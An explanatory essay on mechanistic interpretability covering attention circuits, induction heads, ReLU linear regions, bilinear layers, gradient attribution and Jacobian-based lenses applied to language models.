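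These formulas leave out token order. Many current models use rotary embeddings, which make the match score also depend on the distance between the two tokens. According to *RoVE* (2026), the OV circuit of such a model remains a single fixed matrix.

### Skip-trigrams

Together, a head's two tables describe patterns of three tokens: an earlier token, the current token and the next token. Elhage and colleagues call these patterns skip-trigrams, because any amount of text can come between the first token and the second. In one pattern they found, an earlier "Israel" and a current "K" raise the score of "nes" as the next token, which makes sense because Israel's parliament is the Knesset.

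Most heads in the one-layer model largely copy tokens. By one summary measure, 10 out of 12 raise the score of whatever token they attend to. Some heads can also complete a repeated word that was tokenized differently the first time. For example, "Ralph" is usually a single token when a space precedes it, but it splits into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph, where there is no space. These heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph".

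The tables can also explain mistakes. Suppose a head has learned the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", say with a weight of 0.4. Its OV circuit adds 5 to the scores of both "mind" and "bay" when the head attends fully to "keep". Both words therefore gain 0.4 × 5 = 2 points after either "keep … in" or "keep … at", which means the head has also learned "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The OV circuit's output depends only on the attended token, so the head can't raise the score of "mind" only after "in" and "bay" only after "at". The direct path can partly compensate by lowering the score of "bay" after every "in".

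Elhage and colleagues found many errors of this kind by looking for large entries in the tables. The errors are trivial, but finding them did not require running the model on any text, and they would have been hard to explain from the model's outputs alone.

### The size of the tables

A table with 50,000 rows and 50,000 columns has 2.5 billion entries. A one-layer model with 12 heads has 25 tables, two for each head and one for the direct path, so the full description has 62.5 billion entries. The model has about 79 million weights, so multiplying out the matrices to make each entry readable makes the description about 800 times longer.

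Individual entries can also mislead. If two heads could do the same job, one may do all of it, and the other's entry for that pair of tokens may be zero even if the model uses the pair.

Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of one-layer models to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database. They considered the algorithm no longer mysterious, but the tables contained far too much for anyone to keep in mind. They hoped that someone would find a good way to summarize them.

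Such a summary exists for much smaller models. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer, one-head models to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. These models' tables have only 64 rows and 64 columns, and two short rules describe them well. The head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the next smaller one, and it copies the number it attends to.

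The researchers used this to prove how accurate the models are. The obvious proof is to run a model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, which takes around 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and shows that the average accuracy is 99.92%. By splitting the model into its QK circuit, OV circuit and direct path, they only had to check sequences with at most three different numbers. This took about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer, and proved that the accuracy is at least 95.3%.

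Relying more heavily on the short rules reduced the work to about 2²¹ operations, but the guaranteed accuracy fell to 70%, even though the models were just as accurate as before. Real tables deviate slightly from the rules, and anyone writing a proof without checking the deviations has to assume that they all work against the right answer. Gross and colleagues expect this problem to grow in larger models, where small errors pass through many components. People have also had to write these proofs by hand so far, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes as the main bottleneck.

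### Induction heads

With a second attention layer, heads can use what earlier heads have written. The most important result is the induction head, which continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If the text mentions "Vera Klimt" and "Vera" appears again later, an induction head raises the score of "Klimt". It works in three steps:

1. A head in the first layer attends from every position to the one before it and copies the token it finds there. The residual stream at "Klimt" now also contains the information that the previous token was "Vera".
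2. At the second "Vera", a head in the second layer computes a query from the current token. It matches the key at "Klimt", because that key reflects the copied "Vera". The head therefore attends to "Klimt".
3. The OV circuit of the second head copies "Klimt" to the output.

A single layer has no obvious way to do this. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that "Klimt" and the second "Vera" share no information until a first layer has moved information between positions.

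The path expansion works here too. The match score in the second layer is a sum of terms, and the one that matters for induction is

tᵢᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_O′ W_V′ W_E) tⱼ₋₁

where W_O′ and W_V′ belong to the first-layer head and tⱼ₋₁ is the token before position j. The product in brackets is again a token-by-token table, and induction requires large entries on its diagonal, where the current token is the same as the token before position j. Elhage and colleagues found evidence of this in the weights. They also gave the model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the right places. Ordinary statistics about which words follow each other can't help with random tokens, so this is good evidence that the heads carry out the general rule.

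Their account of the two-layer model needed one correction because a software error had hidden some of the connections between heads. Two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. These two heads can match patterns longer than a single repeated token.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer transformer can't perform induction on long texts unless it is very large. In the proof, Alice has a list of bits and Bob wants to know one of them. They write a sequence in which Alice's bits alternate with Bob's markers. Bob puts a question mark just before the bit he wants and another at the end, so a model that performs induction must output that bit. In a one-layer model, each head only averages over positions, so Alice can average over her own positions in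 advance and send Bob one vector and one number per head. For Bob to be able to recover any bit he likes, her message must contain at least as many bits as her list. The number of heads times the number of dimensions times the bits of precision must therefore grow in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and dimensions is enough, and the precision only has to grow with the logarithm of the length.

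The theorem doesn't fully explain why Elhage and colleagues found no induction heads in their one-layer models. Multiplying 12 heads by 768 dimensions and 16 bits per number gives about 147,000, far more than the 2,048 tokens of text, so the theorem doesn't rule out induction at that size. Sanford and colleagues also mention experiments in which two-layer models learned the task, while one-layer models were hard to train on it.

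Larger models also have induction heads, but reading the weights becomes much more complicated in large models with MLP layers. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied 34 transformers, some with MLP layers, and therefore identified induction heads by their behavior on repeated random tokens. They suspected that these heads account for most of a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They supported this in small attention-only models by removing the heads and measuring how much that ability declined, but their evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

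### How far the linear description reaches

Attention-only transformers are not linear, even with a single layer. The weights in an attention pattern add up to one, so when a head attends more to one token, it attends less to the others. Elhage and colleagues mention this constraint in a footnote, but it allows interactions that no list of skip-trigrams can reproduce.

Suppose a model reads a one-line film review and has to predict the verdict "positive" or "negative". One head attends to "good" or "bad" and adds 2 points to the matching verdict, but if the review contains "not", this head attends almost entirely to "not" and adds nothing. A second head ignores "not" and always adds 1 point to the opposite verdict. For "good", "positive" wins by 2 points to 1. For "not good", only the second head contributes, and "negative" wins by 1 to 0. The model also gets "bad" and "not bad" right. This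 would be impossible if each word contributed a fixed number of points, because "not" has to favor "negative" in "not good" and "positive" in "not bad".

Freezing the attention pattern hides the interaction. If we record the pattern for "not good" and then replace "not" with "very", the frozen model still attends to that position, writes nothing from it, and predicts "negative". The real model would attend to "good" and predict "positive". The frozen model correctly describes how the real model computed its output for one text, but it can be wrong about what the output would be for a different text.

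These models remain easier to follow than most because their nonlinear step acts on numbers that already have a meaning. Each match score is for one pair of positions, and in a one-layer model we can use the QK circuit to compute it from the tokens there. We can skip the residual stream, the queries, the keys and the values, but we still have to look at the attention patterns, so Olah's comparison with a function that needs no intermediate variables is slightly overstated. Layer normalisation adds a smaller complication, because it rescales the paths by an amount that depends on the input.

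Another problem is that the number of paths grows exponentially with depth, and the path expansion was supposed to avoid an exponential number of cases. In each layer, a path can go through any one of the heads or bypass them all, so a model with L layers of H heads has (H + 1)ᴸ paths. With 12 heads per layer, that makes 13 paths for one layer and 169 for two. Of the 169, 144 go through a head in both layers, and Elhage and colleagues call these combinations virtual attention heads. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 4 × 10⁴⁸ paths, even without any MLP layers.

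Most of these paths may not matter. In their two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found that removing all the virtual heads together had little effect. Dong and colleagues proved that if attention layers have no residual stream to carry the original vectors past them, and their weights are not too large, the vectors at all positions rapidly become identical as the network gets deeper. They concluded that deep attention networks rely heavily on short paths. But Elhage and colleagues suspected that virtual heads would be more important in larger models, for instance to find the subject of the previous clause. Nobody seems to have settled this. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which breaks the weights of a small language model into simpler components, by its own account covers very little of that model's attention computations, and does not yet study how the components interact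 across attention layers.

The method also assumes, as Olah states explicitly, that we understand what is at both ends of each path. Tokens mostly meet this condition, although a fragment such as "nes" means little by itself. But in the middle of a full transformer, the ends of a path are usually not tokens. A head in the tenth layer reads a residual stream to which nine MLP layers have contributed, and a table that starts from 50,000 tokens misses those contributions. MLP layers contain two-thirds of a standard transformer's weights, and many heads interact with them, so Elhage and colleagues estimated that their method could explain less than a third of such a model.

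Researchers have since rewritten the tables for full models, using features in place of tokens. In a July 2025 update from Anthropic, Olah describes the OV circuit of a copying head as a map from each feature X to a feature "say X", and that of a previous-token head as a map from X to "the previous token was X". In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain attention patterns in a similar way, by asking which features at the two positions interact to produce a high match score. These tables have the same form as those of the attention-only models, but researchers have to split the activations into features before they can fill in the rows and columns, whereas the token vocabulary was known in advance.

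## Why nonlinear layers remove that shortcut

Adding a ReLU to the hidden units of the copy network is enough to stop it from copying. The hidden layer becomes

hidden layer = (ReLU(a + b), ReLU(a − b))

The second matrix stays the same, so the first output is still half the sum of the two hidden values, and the second is half their difference.

| Input | Hidden layer before the ReLU | Hidden layer after the ReLU | Output |
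|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |

In a linear network, the last output would be the sum of the other two, (1.5, 0.5). Here it is not, so we can no longer use two tests to predict the network's output for other inputs. The effect of one input also depends on the other. Raising b from 0 to 1 changes the output from (3, 0) to (3, 1) when a is 3, but from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) when a is 0, so no single column of numbers describes the effect of b.

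The two layers can no longer be replaced by a single matrix either, because multiplying by a matrix is always additive and this network isn't. W₂W₁ is still the identity matrix, but the network's output equals its input only for some inputs.

We have to look at the hidden units to see which inputs those are. Labeling one unit "sum" and the other "difference" was unnecessary in the linear network. With the ReLU, the second unit equals a − b when a exceeds b and zero otherwise, so the network copies (3, 1) but turns (1, 3) into (2, 2). Rotating the hidden layer by 45 degrees didn't change the function the linear network computed, but with the ReLU, the rotated version maps (1, 1) to (1, 0).

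### A different matrix in each region

The network is still linear as long as no hidden unit switches on or off. The ReLU then sets the same units to zero every time, which a matrix can also do. Our network has two units, so there are four cases:

| Active units | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Both | a > b and a > −b | (a, b) |
| Sum only | b > a and b > −a | ((a + b)/2, (a + b)/2) |
| Difference only | b < a and b < −a | ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2) |
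| Neither | a < b and a < −b | (0, 0) |

This table describes the network completely in terms of its inputs and outputs. For a network this small, we could still skip the hidden units. But the table grows very quickly.

With two inputs, each unit switches along a line, and the lines cut the plane of possible inputs into regions. With more inputs, the lines become planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, give the largest possible number of regions for one layer of n units and d inputs, based on a theorem from 1975:

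C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of n. For our network, the maximum is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. A third unit would raise it to 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, because three lines can cut a plane into at most seven pieces. For an MLP layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 neurons, the maximum is about 10⁴⁰⁰⁰. Premise 4 was about a vector with 10¹²³³ patterns of positive and negative coordinates, so a list of regions could be far longer than the list it was supposed to replace.

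Depth can make the number grow exponentially. Montúfar and colleagues compare a layer to folding a sheet of paper, since it can map several parts of its input space onto the same outputs. Take the function

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

The function t rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. It maps both 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.4, so later layers must produce the same output for both. Applying t ten times takes ten layers of two units and gives a zigzag with 1,024 straight pieces between 0 and 1. A single layer with the same 20 units can produce at most 21 pieces. However, *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that when there are more inputs than neurons, the maximum number of linear pieces is larger for shallow networks than for deep ones.

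Real networks stay far below the exponential maximum. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits and counted the regions in flat two-dimensional slices of the input space. A network with N neurons had roughly N²/2 regions per slice, or about 1,800 for 60 neurons, regardless of how the neurons were divided into layers. The number changed little during training and was similar when the networks had to memorize random data.

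But a slice is only a small part of the input space. The digit images have 784 pixels, so the input space has 784 dimensions, and a single layer of 60 units with random weights divides it into 2⁶⁰ regions, about 10¹⁸. Even a network this small has too many regions to list.

### Regions as the units of description

Even if nobody can list the regions, researchers might still be able to group them. In 2022, researchers at the AI company Conjecture proposed describing networks in terms of regions instead of neurons or directions. They called this the "polytope lens", after the mathematical term for a shape with flat sides.

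The researchers mainly objected that a direction may not keep its meaning when the activation vector gets longer. In a nonlinear network, doubling the vector can switch later neurons on or off and so change the output. When they scaled up an image-recognition network's hidden activations for a picture of a cougar, the network classified the picture as a cheetah.

They gave each region a code with one digit per neuron in the following layers, 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Two neighboring regions have codes that differ in one digit, so the network usually treats them in nearly the same way. The researchers suggested that a feature might be a group of nearby regions with similar transformations. They tested three predictions on the image network InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2:

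- **Small areas of activation space should have a single meaning.** The researchers grouped similar activation vectors with a clustering algorithm, and most groups made sense, such as one for DNA sequences and others for particular emotional states. Clustering the codes also worked, even though the codes contain only ones and zeros.
- **Boundaries between regions should be denser where the meaning changes.** In the image network, activations for pictures of different classes had more boundaries between them, relative to their distance, than activations for pictures of the same class. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it was clearer in later layers.
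- **Scaling an activation should change its meaning where it crosses many boundaries.** This was only partly true. The researchers found a dense shell of boundaries when they scaled activations down. When they scaled them up, the network's answer often changed although there were few boundaries.

The evidence that regions are a better unit than directions is weak. The first result doesn't distinguish between the two, because nearby vectors also point in similar directions. The researchers also used a standard method to extract 64 directions from one layer of GPT-2, expecting that their meanings might change from region to region, but most had a single meaning throughout.

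A more basic objection is that a region doesn't identify what two similar inputs have in common. One reader of the proposal asked how it would handle a photo of a duck on a sunny day. If "duck" and "sunny" are directions, the activation vector is roughly their sum, and the same "sunny" direction appears in a photo of a beach. Clustering puts the two photos in different groups, and neither group represents the sunshine separately. With 30 such properties, each present or absent, we would need up to about a billion groups but only 30 directions.

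One of the researchers agreed that this was a major open question. He suggested looking for directions in the space of codes, so that several could be present at once, but he expected their interactions to make simple addition unreliable. According to the proposal, regions did not yet provide features people can understand independently.

Another reader suggested that layer normalisation should make training favor directions, because the network would have trouble storing information in regions if this rescaling could move a vector into a region with a different meaning. The researchers found this plausible, but noted that regions and directions can be compatible. When all boundaries pass through the origin, each region is a wedge, and rescaling never moves a vector out of its wedge. Our small network has no biases, so its boundaries all pass through the origin. It maps (1, 3) to (2, 2) and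 (10, 30) to (20, 20).

### Layers that multiply

Some nonlinear layers keep part of the shortcut. A bilinear layer computes two sets of weighted sums and multiplies them together, entry by entry:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

The symbol ⊙ stands for this multiplication, and another matrix converts the result into the layer's output. The layer is the gated MLP of current language models without its nonlinear function. It is still not linear, because doubling the input quadruples the output.

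If one weighted sum is 2a + b and the other is a − b, their product is 2a² − ab − b². Every output of a bilinear layer is a sum of this kind, with one coefficient for each pair of inputs. The effect of an input still depends on the others, but only through pairs. If the layers have no biases, 5,050 tests are therefore enough to determine a bilinear layer with 100 inputs, compared with 100 for a linear layer.

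Mathematicians call such an output a quadratic form and write it as xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix that contains the coefficients. They can rewrite it as a weighted sum of squares:

xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

The v's are the eigenvectors of Q. They are directions at right angles to each other, and v·x measures how far x extends along one of them. The λ's are the eigenvalues, which set how much each direction counts. The output ab, for example, has two eigenvectors, along (1, 1) and (1, −1), and it becomes

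ab = (a + b)²/4 − (a − b)²/4

If only a is 1, the two terms cancel. If both inputs are 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. There are no cross terms between eigenvectors, so we can study each one separately and add up their contributions. We can do all of this from the weights, without running the network on any data.

*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to a network with one bilinear layer that recognizes handwritten digits. Each digit has up to 512 eigenvectors, but only a few have large eigenvalues, and keeping a handful per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. Many of the eigenvectors look like pen strokes. For the digit 5, the two most important positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different places. The most important eigenvectors were also similar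 when the researchers retrained the network from scratch.

The method can recover a rule that the investigator doesn't already know. In one test, based on a public interpretability challenge, a network had to output "true" if an image resembled one particular picture of a 1 or its negative, and "false" otherwise. People who solved the challenge earlier had needed the training data and a hint. The method doesn't work on the original network, so Pearce and colleagues had to train a bilinear version, but they could then read the target picture off a single eigenvector.

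They also studied a small language model trained on children's stories. One of its features raises the scores of words like "good" when a negation such as "not" appears in a context that would otherwise call for a negative word. They found from the weights that this feature works much like the product ab, with one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66). A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors equally, so their contributions cancel, while adding a negation strongly activates the positive one. The researchers say they cherry-picked this example. But in models with up to 335 million parameters, they could approximate most of the features they looked at using two eigenvectors per feature, with a correlation above 0.75 when the feature was active.

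### The price of bilinear layers

Pearce and colleagues compared bilinear layers with SwiGLU, the gated design that many current models use. After the same number of passes through the data, the bilinear model's loss, a measure of prediction error, was 1.337, compared with 1.321 for SwiGLU. SwiGLU needed 6% less data to match the bilinear model. With equal training time the gap almost disappeared, because bilinear layers run faster. They also converted an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters by gradually removing the nonlinear function from its gates. This raised the loss by about 0.05, and the increase was still shrinking when they stopped.

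Later results are similar. Riggs (2026), in *tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, trained language models with about 500 million parameters and found that bilinear and SwiGLU layers performed about equally well. A model that also replaced the softmax in attention with a multiplication needed about 4% more data. Riggs warns that the comparison has several flaws and that the true effect could be anywhere from 15% worse to 10% better. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) reports that bilinear layers perform worse in some settings, and proposes a modified function to close the gap while keeping the weights readable. Nobody in this area seems to have trained a bilinear model at the scale of today's leading systems.

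The loss in accuracy is therefore small, but stacked bilinear layers collapse into a single polynomial that can be far too long for anyone to read. Each layer can double the polynomial's degree, so three layers can multiply up to eight inputs together. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) studies a three-layer network of this kind that recognizes house numbers in photographs. Its hidden layers have 256 dimensions, and a polynomial of degree eight in 256 variables can have about 500 trillion terms.

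Dooms and colleagues could still analyze the network because it used little of this freedom. They removed about 70% of its dimensions without losing accuracy, and found that the first two layers were mostly linear. The remaining nonlinearity was essential, since a purely linear model got only 23% of the images right, while the three-layer network got 85.4%. A ReLU network of the same depth got 87.3%. They expect deeper networks to be harder to interpret.

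Researchers can learn something about a deep bilinear network without interpreting it. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score that compares two such networks using only their weights. The score equals 1 exactly when the networks compute the same function, up to a positive scaling factor. In one experiment, the researchers trained a network to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in the corner of an image. The score revealed the change, but comparing the network's outputs on ordinary images did not. The researchers think no practical score of this kind exists for ordinary networks. However, the score only measures how similar two functions are, so someone who understands neither network won't learn from it how they work.

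Understanding a bilinear layer still requires splitting its activations into parts, because each eigenvector is a direction in the layer's input. The architecture makes these parts easier to find by replacing a search through data with a calculation, but the calculation has to start from a meaningful output. The digit network's outputs are the ten digits, but in the middle of a language model the outputs are coordinates of the residual stream, which mean nothing individually, so Pearce and colleagues first had to train sparse autoencoders to find output features.

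An eigenvector also may not have a single meaning. Eigenvectors of the same output must be at right angles, and Pearce and colleagues expect this to be a problem when an output depends on many of them. However, *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (Nema, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) proves that under idealized training conditions, the components of a bilinear layer develop independently of each other, so it should be possible to remove one without disturbing the rest. The experiments were on tasks with a clear algebraic structure, such as modular arithmetic, and the paper doesn't recommend bilinear layers as a general replacement for ReLU.

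### Whether there are parts to find

Nonlinearity explains why we can't skip the intermediate activations, but it doesn't prove that they consist of understandable parts. A network with random weights is also nonlinear, so its layers don't collapse into one matrix. Hanin and Rolnick found about as many regions before training as after. We would have to look at the random network's hidden units to follow its calculations, but we would have no reason to expect those units to mean anything.

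Olah's conclusion is compatible with this. He argues that reverse-engineering requires understandable parts, which leaves open whether a given network has them.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* explicitly assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on any given input, because otherwise its method for splitting up weights would have no separable parts to find. A footnote adds that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist at all outside toy networks. Only studies of trained networks can support this assumption. The pen strokes in the digit classifier are evidence for it, but they come from a network with a single bilinear layer and ten possible answers.

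## Linear approximations of nonlinear networks

A matrix might approximate a nonlinear network closely enough to be useful, even though it can't reproduce the network exactly. Its accuracy depends on how many inputs it has to cover. A gradient describes the network near one input. Freezing the nonlinear steps as they are for one input gives a matrix that is exact for that input but unreliable for all others. Averaging gradients over many texts gives one matrix per layer that is meant to be roughly right for any text.

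### Gradients and saliency maps

The gradient of an output lists how much the output changes per unit of change in each input, as long as the changes are tiny. The gradients of several outputs form the rows of a matrix called the Jacobian, J. For an input x and a small change δ,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ

In a ReLU network, this formula is exact until the change switches a unit on or off, because J is the matrix of the region that contains x. In smoother networks, the error grows gradually. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usable range is smaller where the function curves strongly. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that predictions from 46 Jacobians of single transformer layers were off by about 5% for small changes.

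A saliency map uses the gradient to explain a network's decision. If the network classifies a photo as a dog, the map sets each pixel's brightness by the size of the gradient of the "dog" score with respect to that pixel. The bright pixels are supposed to be the ones that mattered to the decision. Drawing the map doesn't require interpreting any hidden layers.

However, an input can matter even if its gradient is zero. The function

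f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the output is 1, and it would be 0 if x were 0, so it depends on x entirely. But moving x from 2 to 1.9 or 2.1 changes nothing, so the gradient is zero. A network that has more evidence for a dog than it needs could be in the same position, and the saliency map would leave the dog dark.

Gradients also miss inputs that only work together. The neuron ReLU(a + b − 1) detects that a and b are both on. At (0, 0), its gradient with respect to each input is zero, although switching on both inputs would raise its output to 1.

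A method called integrated gradients partly fixes both failures. It starts from a baseline input, such as a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line from it to the actual input. It then multiplies this average by the difference between the two inputs. For f, the gradient between 0 and 2 is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second. The average of 0.5, multiplied by 2, gives x a credit of 1, which is how much f rises. For the "both" neuron, the gradients with respect to a and b are 0 in the first half of the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and 1 in the second, so a and b each get a credit of 0.5.

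The credits always add up to the change in the output, but they don't tell us how the inputs combine:

| Function | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0, 1) | Output at (1, 1) | Credits at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(a + b − 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| (a + b)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The first function needs both inputs, the second needs only one, and the third takes their average. The inputs receive the same credits in all three cases, even though the functions give different outputs when one input is off. The credits also depend on the baseline, which someone has to choose.

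### An exact matrix for one text

A gradient normally predicts only how the output changes. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the gradient at an input by that input also gives the output itself. For example, the copy network with a ReLU turns (1, 3) into (2, 2). Its Jacobian at that input has 0.5 in every entry, and multiplying (1, 3) by this matrix gives (2, 2) again.

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, found a way to do the same for language models. Their nonlinear steps aren't ReLUs, but each one multiplies or divides something by a quantity that depends on the input. Golden runs the model on a text and freezes these quantities at the values they take there: the attention weights, the number that layer normalisation divides by, and one side of each gated MLP. Everything that remains is linear. For a text of k tokens, the model's computation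 becomes

y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + Jₖxₖ

where each x is the starting vector of one token and y is the final vector from which the model predicts the next token. Golden calls the matrices the detached Jacobian, because the software "detaches" the frozen values before it computes derivatives. Elhage and colleagues had frozen attention patterns in the same way in 2021, but only in models without MLP layers.

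The bilinear product (2a + b)(a − b) from the previous section behaves like a gate. At the input (3, 1) it equals 7 × 2 = 14. If we freeze the first factor at 7, we get the linear function 7a − 7b, which also gives 14 at (3, 1). The ordinary gradient there is (11, −5), and its dot product with the input is 28, twice the true output.

The gradient predicts changes better, though. If a rises from 3 to 4, the product rises to 27. The gradient predicts 14 + 11 = 25, whereas the frozen function gives only 21 because it leaves out the effect of a on the frozen factor. Golden likewise notes that the detached Jacobian is nearly exact at the input where it is computed but not at nearby inputs.

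Golden tested the method on open models from six families, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, with up to 70 billion parameters. It reproduced the output vector with an error of about one millionth of the typical variation in the vector's entries, or about one thousandth with lower-precision numbers. The ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce the output.

A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into terms that each map one input direction to one output direction. In Llama 3.2 3B, each token's matrix has 3,072 rows and columns, but a few of these terms accounted for most of its effect. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the model predicts "most". Golden translated the main output directions into tokens and often got "most" and "one". The input directions corresponded to words from the text, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and to words with no clear connection to it.

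The tiny error is weak evidence that the matrices explain anything. For any nonzero input and any output, some matrix maps the input to the output, however the network works. For example, 4.2a + 1.4b is also 14 at (3, 1). Golden's matrices are more plausible as explanations because they use the model's own weights and gate values, but someone still has to decide what to freeze. If we freeze the second factor of the product at 2, we get 4a + 2b, which is also 14, and b adds 2 to the output. With the other choice, b subtracts 7. So we can't tell from an exact matrix whether b raised or lowered the output.

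The more interesting result is that a few directions suffice, since nothing in the method forces this. But it holds for one text at a time, and another text may need different directions. Golden has to compute new matrices for every sequence, so they don't give a general description of the model. The frozen values also make the model treat different texts differently, so explaining why the matrices change requires looking at the gates and attention patterns inside the model. Attribution graphs, which trace how learned features affect each other on one text, rely on similar freezing.

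### Averaging over many texts

A single matrix can approximate the network on all texts, but with some error on each. The simplest such approximation is the logit lens from 2020. It multiplies the residual stream of a middle layer by W_U, the matrix that normally turns the final vector into scores for every token, as if the layers in between did nothing. This works fairly well in late layers but less well in earlier ones, where the model often represents a concept along a different direction from the one it uses at the end.

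*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes a correction in which researchers train a linear map plus a bias for each layer to predict the model's final output. The tuned lens can predict this output so well that it hides intermediate steps. On a question about the color of Mars, it showed the answer "red" from early on and hid the intermediate step "Mars".

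That comparison comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They compute how a small change in the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t would affect the final residual stream at the same position and every later one. Then they average:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h_ℓ(t) over all texts, all positions t and all t′ ≥ t

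The average covers 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. To read an activation vector h, they use this one matrix in place of all the later layers:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling before the final step. The result ranks all tokens by how strongly the activation would push the model, on average, to output each one now or later.

The copy network with a ReLU has a different matrix in each of its four regions. If inputs fall into the regions equally often, the average of these matrices halves its input. It turns (3, 1) into (1.5, 0.5) and (1, 3) into (0.5, 1.5), while the network's real outputs are (3, 1) and (2, 2). Both results are wrong, but the average correctly captures that, on balance, the first input drives the first output and the second drives the second. It misses the effect of b on the first output, which is 0.5 in one region and −0.5 in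 another, so it cancels out.

Yan and colleagues explain when such an average is a good choice. If the activations follow a normal distribution, the averaged Jacobian has exactly the slope of the best linear fit to the network:

average of J = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

Cov stands for covariance, and the right-hand side is the standard formula for linear regression. Real activations don't follow a normal distribution exactly, and even the best linear fit misses the network's curvature. In the open model Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that both errors grew with the number of layers between the activation and the output.

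The top words on the list often name something that appears in neither the text nor the answer. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42 and 49 in later layers. The lens also showed "orange" while Sonnet 4.5 was copying a sentence about a painting, because the researchers had told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits.

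However, the matrix is a poor replacement for the later layers. Gurnee and colleagues compared how well the lenses predicted the model's next token, and the J-lens did worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. They consider this an advantage. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026) gives a plausible reason. Linear regression learns everything that tends to follow from an activation, including conclusions that later layers have yet to compute. A derivative describes the effect of a change too small to set off much further processing, so it mostly reflects what the activation already contains.

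The averaged matrix helps people interpret the hidden layers, but it predicts the output too poorly to let them skip those layers, as they could in a linear network.

### Changing what the lens reads

A plausible list of words doesn't show that the model uses them. Each token has a lens vector, a direction in the residual stream that raises the token's score. To test whether the model uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues measure how far an activation extends along the vectors for two tokens, swap the two numbers, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, strengths of 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant" would become 1 and 5. After the researchers swapped "spider" and "ant", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the question about legs with 6 instead of 8.

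They tried this on 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The top answer changed to fit the replacement in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate steps took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers directly, so the model seems to use the intermediate step before it has the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that swapping the intermediate steps works simply because the vector for "ant" contains some of the vector for "6".

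Several calculations can also use the same direction. Replacing the "France" direction with the "China" direction changed Sonnet 4.5's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It tended to fail when the original concept was weak in the lens.

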